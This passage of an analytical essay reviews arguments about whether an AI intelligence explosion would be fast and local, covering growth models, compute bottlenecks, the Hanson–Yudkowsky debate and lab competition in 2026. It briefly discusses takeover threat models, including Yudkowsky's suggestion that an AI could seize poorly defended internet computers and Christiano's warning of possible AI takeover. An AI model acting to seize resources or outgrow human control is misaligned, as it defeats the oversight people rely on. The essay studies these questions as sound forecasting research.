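If computing power stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is faster than exponential whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. With the same values as before, *λ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5, *r* is now 1.3. The only change is that each discovery now adds to the workforce. Ideas are still as hard to find as they were for the human researchers, and an extra researcher still helps as much.

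This seriously weakens the analogy with civilization, because a human research community could slow down decade after decade while an AI community with the same *λ* and *β* exploded. However, the model doesn't provide values for *λ* and *β*, and it assumes that AI does all the research. Ord adds that it describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, since the computers run more and more researchers of the same quality. He suggests treating it as a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

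Naam's own calculation from 2014, which Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, was pessimistic. Naam thought designing minds probably gets harder faster than the minds get better. In one version, a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work to build. Suppose a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2 in a year, which is 4 units of work. The new mind works twice as fast, so it does 8 units in the next year and builds a mind of intelligence 2.83, the square root of 8. Later minds reach 3.36, 3.67, 3.83 and so on, but never 4.

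That ceiling appears only if every AI starts from scratch. If each one keeps its predecessors' work and does only the additional work, intelligence rises by about the same amount every year, without limit. In Jones's terms, *β* is 2 and *r* is 0. Naam is still right that there is no explosion, but that result depends entirely on the assumed difficulty. If a mind twice as intelligent took only 1.4 times as much work, *r* would be 1.5.

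Naam's evidence for steep difficulty came from computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. Gwern replies that such problems are hardest when the answer must be exact. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is a textbook example of an intractable problem, yet researchers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. Gwern also objects that Naam holds computing power fixed, when a capable AI could get more. These are good reasons to distrust the comparison with chemistry, but they don't show that *β* is small for AI design.

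### How short can the loop get?

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Somebody has to design the next system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of this process the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite at a definite date.

If every loop takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can become enormous but not infinite in a finite time. To become infinite, it would need infinitely many loops to fit into a finite time, so the length of a loop would have to shrink towards zero quickly. Loops that take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total length grows without limit. Halving the length each time is fast enough, and capability would then become infinite even if each loop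 added only a single point.

In a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, AIs take over the work of doubling computing speeds and run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and the whole infinite series takes four years. The next table adds a minimum loop time to this example.

| Shortest possible loop | Doublings in the first five years | Total increase in speed |
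|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 4-fold |
| 1 year | 4 | 16-fold |
| 6 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| 1 month | 18 | about 260,000-fold |

In each row, growth becomes ordinary exponential growth once the loop reaches its minimum duration. Ord's result therefore makes a literal singularity much less likely, but it does little to support skeptics of an intelligence explosion unless that minimum is long. Ord points out that AI research running at a constant ten times its old speed would fit a decade of progress into every year.

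The minimum time for one loop depends on what the loop includes. Ord estimates that it takes decades to replace the machines that print chips, months to improve the main phase of training, and seconds to redesign the software that surrounds a finished model. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower loops also make progress. He finds it plausible that growth speeds up while automation shortens the loop, continues at a high exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and levels off as capability nears some ceiling.

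Testing is one reason each round of improvement may take a minimum amount of time. Hertling agreed with Naam that there would be no explosion within days, and imagined an AI so large that it could try only one change at a time. If it had 1,000 ideas and each took ten hours of training and two of testing, a single round would last 1.4 years. It would take less time if the AI could test its ideas on smaller versions of itself. But *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, lists among the possible limits that testing could take more work as systems improve. It also warns that a large gain in one generation needn't shorten the next.

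Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic about shortening the loop. They study an explosion driven only by better software, with the stock of computers fixed. If training became 30 times as efficient, developers could train a system ten times as large in a third of the time. If the first training run lasts two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, all the runs together last 20 months. If each takes 75 percent as long, the total is eight months. This is Solomonoff's series with smaller reductions at each step, and a minimum loop time would interrupt it in the same way.

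### The work that stays slow

AI might also speed up only part of each loop. Yudkowsky guesses that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster would speed up progress about 50 times. By Amdahl's law, this implies that about 1.9 percent of the work stays at the old pace. If 10 percent does, the gain is only about 10-fold, so raising the slow share by about 8 percentage points cuts the forecast speedup to about a fifth.

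Yudkowsky also guesses that computers running 1,000 times faster, with ordinary human researchers, might speed up progress by at most a factor of five. A fivefold speedup would imply that waiting for computers makes up about 80 percent of the work, whereas the 50-fold guess implies that thinking makes up 98 percent. Both guesses can be right only if these shares shift as researchers change how they work, and Yudkowsky does expect fast thinkers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. Amdahl's law is too pessimistic to the extent that people or AIs can replace slow work with fast work.

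Humans may have to do some of the slow work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of them only by humans. More efficient AI supplies more labour for the other tasks, while more capable AI also reduces the share that only humans can do. In the simplest case, the largest possible speed-up would double if AI learned to do half of the human-only work. This bottleneck can shrink as fast as AI improves, so today's limit is a poor guide to the limit a few years later.

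The objection about computing power is harder to answer. Vinding argues that even a million times as many software developers would soon be waiting for hardware and energy. Eth and Davidson try to answer this with a software explosion that needs no new hardware, but the AI researchers would still have to share the existing computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several separate bottlenecks, including data and the computing power needed for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers.

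### Can thinking replace computing power?

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. When *σ* is 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When it is 1 or higher, enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. When it is between 0 and 1, adding labour while computing power stays fixed speeds up research, but only up to a limit. If labour and computing power count equally at the start, that limit is a factor of 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

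| Elasticity *σ* | Largest possible speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson puts the limit for the 0.83 case at about 30-fold, even with an unlimited supply of godlike AIs. He quotes the research group Epoch AI, which argues that any acceleration from software would end once computing power ran short, but knows of no good estimate of how soon.

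*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is a first attempt to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power, and its two models produce opposite results. In the baseline model, labour replaces computing power easily, so a shortage of computing power need not stop an explosion. In the alternative model, labour can barely replace computing power (*σ* is about 0), so extra labour achieves almost nothing by itself.

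The models differ in whether the size of a useful experiment grows with the newest AI model. A company with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many experiments of a given size. But if an experiment must be, say, a tenth as large as the newest model to be informative, and the newest model has also grown tenfold, the company can run no more useful experiments than before. The alternative model accounts for this growth. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they had limited data on research computing and wages, and hope to run randomized trials.

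A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a version of Davidson's article, objected that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has already changed by several orders of magnitude. If *σ* were well below 1, a shortage of one or the other should have stalled progress by now, and neither has. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple formula, but less so if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the newest models, because those models grew along with the computing power.

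Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to rely less on large experiments. One is to extrapolate from smaller ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing research, with plenty of time to think, could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on methods that need little training. Eth and Davidson admit that relying on these workarounds might slow progress substantially, even if it doesn't stop it.

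Whether the workarounds are good enough depends largely on whether discoveries made with small models also hold for large ones. Josephson treats this question as central to the dispute in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* If the most important ideas show their value only at large scale, a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers will have trouble telling good ideas from bad ones. OpenAI's success with GPT-4 shows that researchers can predict how a known method will scale, but this is only partly reassuring because it is harder to find out whether a new method will scale.

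### How large are the returns to software research?

Eth and Davidson try to measure whether better software would speed up its own improvement. They ask how many times software doubles in quality each time cumulative research on it doubles. They call this number *r*, but it is on a different scale from the number in the growth equation, so it is written *s* here. In Jones's model, *s* is *λ*/*β*. Both numbers equal 1 at the point where growth starts to outpace an exponential, and both place a system on the same side of that point.

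Suppose that AI does all the research and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/*s* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *s* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold within a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the pace in early 2025, but progress keeps slowing down. If *s* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

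Most of their evidence comes from Epoch AI's central estimates for particular fields.

| Field | Estimate of *s* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. They made the very rough estimate for algorithms in general themselves, dividing the typical yearly gain in efficiency (28 percent) by the yearly growth in American programmers and computer science degrees (7 percent).

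They then adjust these estimates by judgment. The estimates leave out improvements that developers add after the main training, as well as entirely new capabilities, and each omission might justify doubling *s*. That gives a range of about 1 to 4. But researchers in these fields also had more computing power every year, which wouldn't be true in a software explosion, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

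This range covers almost the entire dispute. If there is no duplicated effort, an *s* of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of 0, which is the linear progress Chollet expects. An *s* of 2 corresponds to an *r* of 1.5, which in the earlier example gave a 400-fold gain in 1.9 years. Eth and Davidson's numbers support their view that an explosion is plausible, but they don't support much confidence that one will or won't happen.

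Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a more detailed model that includes the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, the diminishing returns to many researchers working in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden say that both papers draw heavily on the same estimates from 2024, so their model is useful for working out what those estimates imply, but it isn't independent evidence that returns are high.

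Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, expect limits on computing power to reduce the returns more than Eth and Davidson do. According to a summary posted with *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they consider a case in which computing power accounts for two thirds of research input and labour for one third. Eight times as much labour then counts as only twice as much research. This cuts the effective returns by about two thirds, to below 1, whereas Eth and Davidson's correction for fixed hardware only halves them. Dividing Eth and Davidson's original range of 1 to 4 by three would give about 0.3 to 1.3, mostly below 1, where progress slows down.

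Thorstad makes the broader philosophical case against an explosion. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks will appear, that chips are approaching physical limits, and that exponentially more computing power has often brought only linear gains. To increase a thousandfold, intelligence would have to double about ten times in a row despite these obstacles.

But ideas can get much harder to find without preventing an explosion. In the figures from Bloom and colleagues, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about five times for every doubling in research effort. Davidson's estimates of *s* for computer hardware are between 5 and 7, far above the threshold. On these numbers, Intel's progress would have accelerated if its workforce had grown with the speed of its chips. The estimates are probably somewhat too high, since chips also got cheaper through experience and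 mass production. Much of the research money also paid for bigger experiments, which extra thinkers wouldn't have supplied.

Thorstad's evidence of linear gains depends on the choice of scale, as the chess ratings do. Ord finds that a change of scale doesn't affect whether capability becomes infinite by a certain date. For example, if a measure of capability becomes infinite by then, so does its logarithm. But a change of scale can affect whether growth is faster than exponential, which is the more practical question.

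The argument from physical limits is certainly right in the long run. Eth and Davidson accept that *s* must eventually fall to 0, but they see no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, while developers were already using close to 10^26 to train the largest AI systems. That suggests room for at least a hundredfold gain in training efficiency, or six to seven doublings. The real room for improvement could be smaller, because the comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, or much larger, because nobody has shown that the brain learns as efficiently as anything can.

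Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* identifies that driver as software, and better measurements of today's returns would be of limited help. Ord warns that measuring returns over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns may rise or fall later. Near the threshold, ordinary measurement errors would also make it hard to tell which side a system was on. Ord suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments on the inputs, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much less the teams with small budgets discover.

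## Could one AI project outgrow the rest of the world?

The growth models describe how fast AI research as a whole might speed up, but not whether one laboratory would keep the gains. According to the introduction to Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), belief in a fast takeoff is now widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs. But a fast takeoff need not be local, meaning concentrated in one project, and Hanson has argued for many years that it won't be.

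He doesn't dispute that smarter machines may greatly speed up economic growth. But he finds it hard to believe that one small project's machine could go, within weeks, from usually losing to a single person with ordinary tools to being able to take over the world.

Much of the argument about AI safety depends on whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. People keep companies and governments in check through law, competition, social norms and politics. Hanson thinks these methods could also work on AI systems, provided each system is only a small part of the world. The methods would fail against a system more powerful than everybody else combined, and safety would then depend largely on whether its builders had got the first design right.

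### From one person's ability to the whole world's

Bostrom described such a takeoff in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Hanson replied the same year. Bostrom plots one system's ability over time and marks three points on the curve. The system reaches the "human baseline" when it matches a typical adult who can use the information and technology now available in developed countries. At the "crossover", the system's own work starts to contribute more to its further improvement than the work others do on it. At the "civilization baseline", it matches the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity.

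Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. He also expects the first project to go through takeoff alone, unless competing projects agree beforehand to collaborate widely. Countries took years or decades to match one another's nuclear weapons and rockets, and a similar delay between AI projects would leave the first one in sole control.

Both baselines on Bostrom's graph are flat. Hanson takes this to mean that the project shares nothing with the outside world, and that everyone else's tools barely improve in the meantime. Flat baselines are a fair approximation if the takeoff lasts a few days, but not if it lasts several years, because a system that matched the civilization of 2014 could still be well behind the civilization of its own time.

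If the project starts with a thousandth of the world's capability, it has to double about ten more times than the rest of the world does to catch up. The world economy doubles roughly every 15 years, so to catch up within a year, the project would have to double about every five weeks.

Hanson asks how a small project could outgrow the rest of the world when everyone else is already innovating as well as they can. A feedback loop could explain this only if it were much stronger inside the project than outside. If better software makes it easier to write more software, for example, programmers outside the project benefit too.

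### Modules, markets and a blacksmith

Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks on average. Brains achieve this with many specialized modules that evolution has refined, and programmers have spent decades building libraries of software modules. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To out-innovate the world across that range, a project would need much better versions of all of them. Hanson thinks a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could not produce nearly that much innovation.

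Innovations also spread through trade. A team that improves a module usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets customers build on the improvement. A project that keeps its improvements secret denies them to rivals, but it gives up revenue it could have used to grow.

Hanson compares believers in a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that something powerful called "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it about in the town square while everyone bows. But industry took thousands of inventions and exists in thousands of places. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting AI to develop similarly, with various people improving various technologies, as when gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the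 railroad.

The history of industry isn't entirely reassuring, though. Great Britain had about 1 percent of the world's people in 1800, and a century later its empire ruled nearly a quarter of the world's population. This was not a local explosion, because Britain already had colonies before it had many steam engines, and other countries caught up within decades. But the fact that thousands of inventors contributed to industrial growth did not protect the people Britain conquered.

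Hanson also doubts that a single breakthrough in system architecture could give one team a decisive lead. In nine years as an AI researcher, ending in the 1990s, he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson says that people who believe in such a breakthrough must expect both that some undiscovered set of innovations is powerful enough for the first team to find it to win, and that the team will keep it secret for long enough. This sounds to him like a comic-book plot about a super-villain.

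One reader of Hanson's 2014 reply objected that great changes often come from new ways of using existing things. One example was Malcolm McLean, who reorganized global trade around a standard metal box without inventing ships or trucks. I think this example supports Hanson, because other shipping companies adopted containers and McLean did not gain control of world trade.

A project might also win without innovating more than its rivals. Hanson grants that it could instead become extremely good at theft. In their published debate, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. The gains would stay more local than those from ordinary innovation, because two AIs can't both have full use of the same chip the way they can both use the same idea.

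### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

In Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, people use one tool to improve a second, the second to improve a third, and the third to improve the first. The company plans to sell a few minor patents, keep its main improvements for its own toolmakers, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson thinks that short, strong cycles of tool improvement can produce a burst of progress but usually run out quickly. He counts no more than three such cycles in human history that greatly changed the world economy's growth rate.

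Hanson thinks the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including designing better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the system of links that the web later adopted.

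Engelbart seemed to have everything UberTool needed. He understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, he had a skilled team, and the team used its own tools. Yet the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

Hanson doesn't think Engelbart was missing a key idea. He doubts it would have made much difference even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. Useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

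Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart could not have outgrown the rest of the world, but he thinks this was because the computer helped with too little of the work. Cutting and pasting text is much easier than retyping it, but the writer still has to think of something to say. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing went into dealing with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent would have been only 2 percent.

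Even a large gain in productivity doesn't necessarily lead to another one. Yudkowsky's example is an optimizing compiler, a program that turns other programs into faster ones. If people run it on its own code, it may become 50 percent faster. But it still applies the same optimizations, so running it on its own code again makes it no faster.

Engelbart's team also relied on the outside world for most of its technology. If a team produces 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own research speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent. To outgrow the rest of the world, a project would itself have to do most of the work that drives its progress. Yudkowsky thinks an AI able to do this intellectual work could make that possible, whereas Engelbart's mouse and text editor could not.

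Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. But they make different predictions about what happens once machines can have the thousands of small insights themselves. If such insights come mainly from thinking, a laboratory could run a million copies of an AI and produce them in private. But more copies would be a poor substitute for a million different customers if the insights come from contact with those customers and their problems.

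One reader of the debate argued that Engelbart eventually succeeded, since today's computers and the internet are the UberTool, and that civilization is already exploding, as Tyler also argued. Yudkowsky agreed that humanity is in a "foom" relative to the rest of the biosphere, but suggested keeping the word for things that go very fast relative to us. Another reader pointed out that a foom would then always seem to lie in the future for anyone keeping pace with the growth. A third answered that humans might not be the ones keeping pace.

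### Could insights cascade inside one system?

Yudkowsky made his case for sudden gains in a 2008 post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. In a cascade, one innovation leads to a different one. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. In a cycle, the output of a process feeds back into the same process.

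His example of a cycle is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, and it keeps growing if each causes more than one. Fermi calculated that the reactor would pass this threshold between its 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, his team slowly withdrew the control rods until each split was causing an average of 1.0006 further splits. The neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, so the intensity doubled 14 times, increasing about 16,000-fold.

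Someone extrapolating from the pile's first 56 layers would have expected nothing special from the 57th. Yudkowsky admits that a self-improving AI would be less regular than the pile, because nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. But he expects a jump when AI systems can do AI theory themselves. He also thinks human programmers with a crucial insight into intelligence could gain a sudden advantage over those without it.

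A commenter complained that Hanson would not have disputed any of the reactor story. Fermi could use theory to work out which layer mattered, but Yudkowsky had no comparable calculation for AI. This seems right to me as far as it goes. The example shows that steady inputs can produce abrupt results, but not that AI research is close to such a threshold.

The comparison also fails on where the growth happens. Neutrons that escaped from Fermi's pile set off no reaction elsewhere, because nobody had stacked uranium nearby. An idea that leaks from an AI laboratory may reach a rival with the same kind of chips and a similar model. A chain reaction of insights could therefore be sudden and still happen in several laboratories at nearly the same time.

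### Gradual, shared and still very fast

Paul Christiano takes a position between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says he expects a "slow takeoff", which he defines as the world economy doubling over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. But an economy that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year, compared with about 5 percent for one that doubles in 15. The whole world would be growing nearly twice as fast as China did on average during its boom years.

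Christiano's main reason is that before one developer can train a very powerful AI, another can train a slightly worse one. The worse one would already be doing valuable work, so the best system would arrive in a world that AI had changed and would have close competitors. On this view, a "slow" takeoff brings large effects *earlier* than a fast one, because AI becomes useful before any final breakthrough.

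Yudkowsky replied that evolution could produce *Homo erectus*, a slightly worse human, before it could produce a human. But *Homo erectus* did not build a slightly worse civilization. A reader estimated how short the equivalent interval might be for AI. *Homo erectus* appeared about 2 million years ago, and life about 3.77 billion years ago. The same fraction of the 65 years since AI research began is about twelve days.

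This is a loose analogy. Evolution had no goal of producing civilizations, and growing shared culture may explain much of the human leap. AI companies, by contrast, work hard to find profitable uses for each new model, so a slightly worse model is less likely to go unused.

Even if Christiano is right about the early stages, a small head start could later become a very large advantage. If rivals copy, after a fixed delay, everything the leader does, the leader's advantage depends on how much its capability grows during that delay.

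| Time for capability to double | Lead if rivals are 1 month behind | 3 months behind | 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.06-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 month | 2-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 1 week | 20-fold | 8,000-fold | 67 million-fold |

At roughly today's pace, a laboratory three months behind is a serious competitor. If capability doubled every week, that laboratory would be too far behind to compete, even if copying continued and no single step was large. The bottom row of the table is an extreme case, because each round of improvement would have to be very short. Rivals might also copy faster once their own AIs did the copying. Still, the table gives some support to Bostrom's claim that ordinary delays between projects could decide the outcome, and it means that a takeoff that starts out shared may not stay shared.

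Davidson, who has made some of the most detailed estimates of the returns to software research, has also modelled a gradual takeoff. In his model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do them all. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The change is gradual from month to month, but many governments take longer than three years to pass and apply a major law.

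### The leading laboratories in late 2026

In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in an industry gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger when competitors have unequal resources, when earlier wins make later ones easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they buy from one another. Yudkowsky agreed with everything on the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

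AI companies meet several of the conditions that keep rivals close. They buy chips from many of the same suppliers, hire one another's staff and read the same research. Their models have also stayed close. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, an index of general capability, and trailed it by three points on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter (*AI #195*, 2026). Models with equal scores can still differ in usefulness. By early December, Mowshowitz considered Astra highly intelligent but less useful in many ways than it had been (*AI #197*, 2026). A gap like that can lose a company customers, but it is far smaller than the thousandfold advantage that a local explosion would require.

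Methods have spread quickly, even when a company tried to keep them secret. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and every leading developer adopted it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without explaining how to train one. Just over four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published its method and made R1 an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run.

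That case was unusually quick, and open-weight models may not always follow so closely. In the December newsletter, Mowshowitz warns that some new AI capabilities might have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. He implies that they do have one but gives no figure. Even a few months' delay could mean a large gap in capability, as the table shows.

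Public comparisons can also miss models that a laboratory has not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. ChatGPT came out in between, running on a weaker model, so for several months outsiders were comparing OpenAI's rivals with a model OpenAI had already surpassed. A laboratory today could also hold back its best model and use it to speed up its own research. The close scores are therefore good evidence against a large lead among released models, but weaker evidence against a hidden lead of a few months.

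All this fits Hanson's predictions about copying and competition fairly well. Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 that a "brain in a box in a basement" might outgrow human society, but today's leaders are large companies that sell access to their models and depend on outside suppliers. Still, these companies are small compared with the world as a whole. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) puts the number of people working on frontier AI research only in the thousands. If one leading company pulled ahead, the "rest of the world" that might catch up would mostly be a few rivals.

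Hanson's account of how AI would improve has done much worse. In 2014 he thought that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", as programmers slowly accumulated better modules. Twelve years later, according to GovAI, OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Developers also found that training one large network on varied data made it better at translation, programming and mathematics together. There was something like one place to improve intelligence, or at least far fewer places than Hanson expected. But everyone could learn the method, so it didn't let one project outgrow the rest of the world.

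Hanson was still arguing against a local explosion in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI. He said on Richard Hanania's podcast that firms are already "superintelligences" and improve only slowly, according to the episode's description in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023). Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson put the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world at less than 1 percent. In 2019, Hanson had told interviewers that it was too early to put much effort into the risk, since people would know more about the problem later (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*).

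In his 2023 restatement, Hanson adds that an exploding project would have to stop others from using its key innovation throughout the explosion, and would have to manage its own enormous growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that a superintelligence could build a productive economy of its own from scratch and would find the coordination easy. A commenter there objects that this assumes the conclusion, because an AI would have those powers only after it had pulled away from the others, so the powers can't explain how it pulled away or why its owners failed to notice.

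I think the commenter is right about that, and the laboratories' record so far also supports Hanson's view. But that record predates Bostrom's crossover. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision. If people still supply most of the direction, the feedback loop Yudkowsky worries about is still weak, and he would not necessarily expect one laboratory to have left the others behind yet.

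Christiano's picture of several close competitors and steady improvement fits the evidence best, but it no longer reassures him much. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If AI transformed the world that soon, it would probably be a fast takeoff by Christiano's own definition, because the world economy has been growing at only a few percent a year and would have almost no time to complete a four-year doubling first.

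## If advanced AI is itself a society, must its growth be gradual?

The close race between the leading laboratories suggests that advanced AI may arrive as many systems rather than one. Evans and colleagues argue that this would continue a pattern in which each jump in intelligence came from a new form of social organization rather than better brains. Language made cumulative culture possible, and writing, law and bureaucracy then put knowledge into institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy as a whole.

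On this view, the intelligence moving into computers is social, because language models learn from a vast record of people communicating. One person may direct many agents, and one agent may serve many people. An agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. The whole system would grow "like a city" rather than like a single mind.

To show that social life drove intelligence, Evans and colleagues cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's finding that primate intelligence rose with group size. But Dunbar's hypothesis is that life in larger groups favoured larger brains, so individual brains improved as well.

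The sequence also doesn't include any speeds. Cities grow slowly partly because people have to be born or move there, and AI agents don't have that limit. Evans and colleagues never say the growth will be slow. Like Weyl, they mainly draw a lesson about how to build AI. They want institutions in which AI systems check one another, such as a labour department's AI auditing a company's hiring program. They also think policies against a single all-powerful machine may be aimed at something that will never exist.

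### A conversation inside one model

Evans and colleagues say that even a single model reasons as a group. Their evidence is an experiment in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which two of them co-wrote. The team gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics and science to four ordinary models and to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Another AI model then read the working and counted how often the six models asked and answered their own questions, changed perspective, set perspectives against each other or reconciled them.

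DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained questions followed by answers about 35 percentage points more often than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base. It contained changes of perspective about 21 points more often. Both differences account for the greater length of R1's reasoning.

To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model that imitates DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into 32,768 features, and chose one that is active mostly in conversations, at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened or weakened this feature while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

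| "Surprise" feature | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Making the model more easily surprised doubled its accuracy, but weakening the surprise feature lowered accuracy by only about three points, which is odd if the model's ability depends on an inner conversation. Surprise may also help simply by making the model doubt itself. With the feature strengthened, the model checked its results about six more times per puzzle. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, habits like checking and working backwards from the target account for roughly a fifth of the gain. The rest could come from the conversation itself or from something they didn't measure.

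They also trained two small models, first on worked solutions and then by rewarding correct answers. The solutions were written as dialogues for some copies and as monologues about the same problems for others. After 40 steps of reward training, one model solved 38 percent of the puzzles if it had started with dialogues and 28 percent if it had started with monologues. For the other model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent. A copy that skipped the worked solutions developed conversational habits without being rewarded for them, and eventually caught up with the copy that had started with dialogues. So conversation seems to be a good way for small models to learn to solve puzzles.

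Whether this makes a model a society depends partly on definitions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by a different team (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), counts a model that reflects on its own work as a single agent, because all its decisions come from one loop. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether the model's reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind imagining such a discussion.

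How fast advanced AI can grow depends less on whether it counts as a society than on how long its parts take to communicate and learn. The voices in one model's reasoning share a memory and a neural network, and the next training run improves them all at once. Even if they count as a society, they don't face the slow communication and decades of training that hold human groups back.

### The global brain

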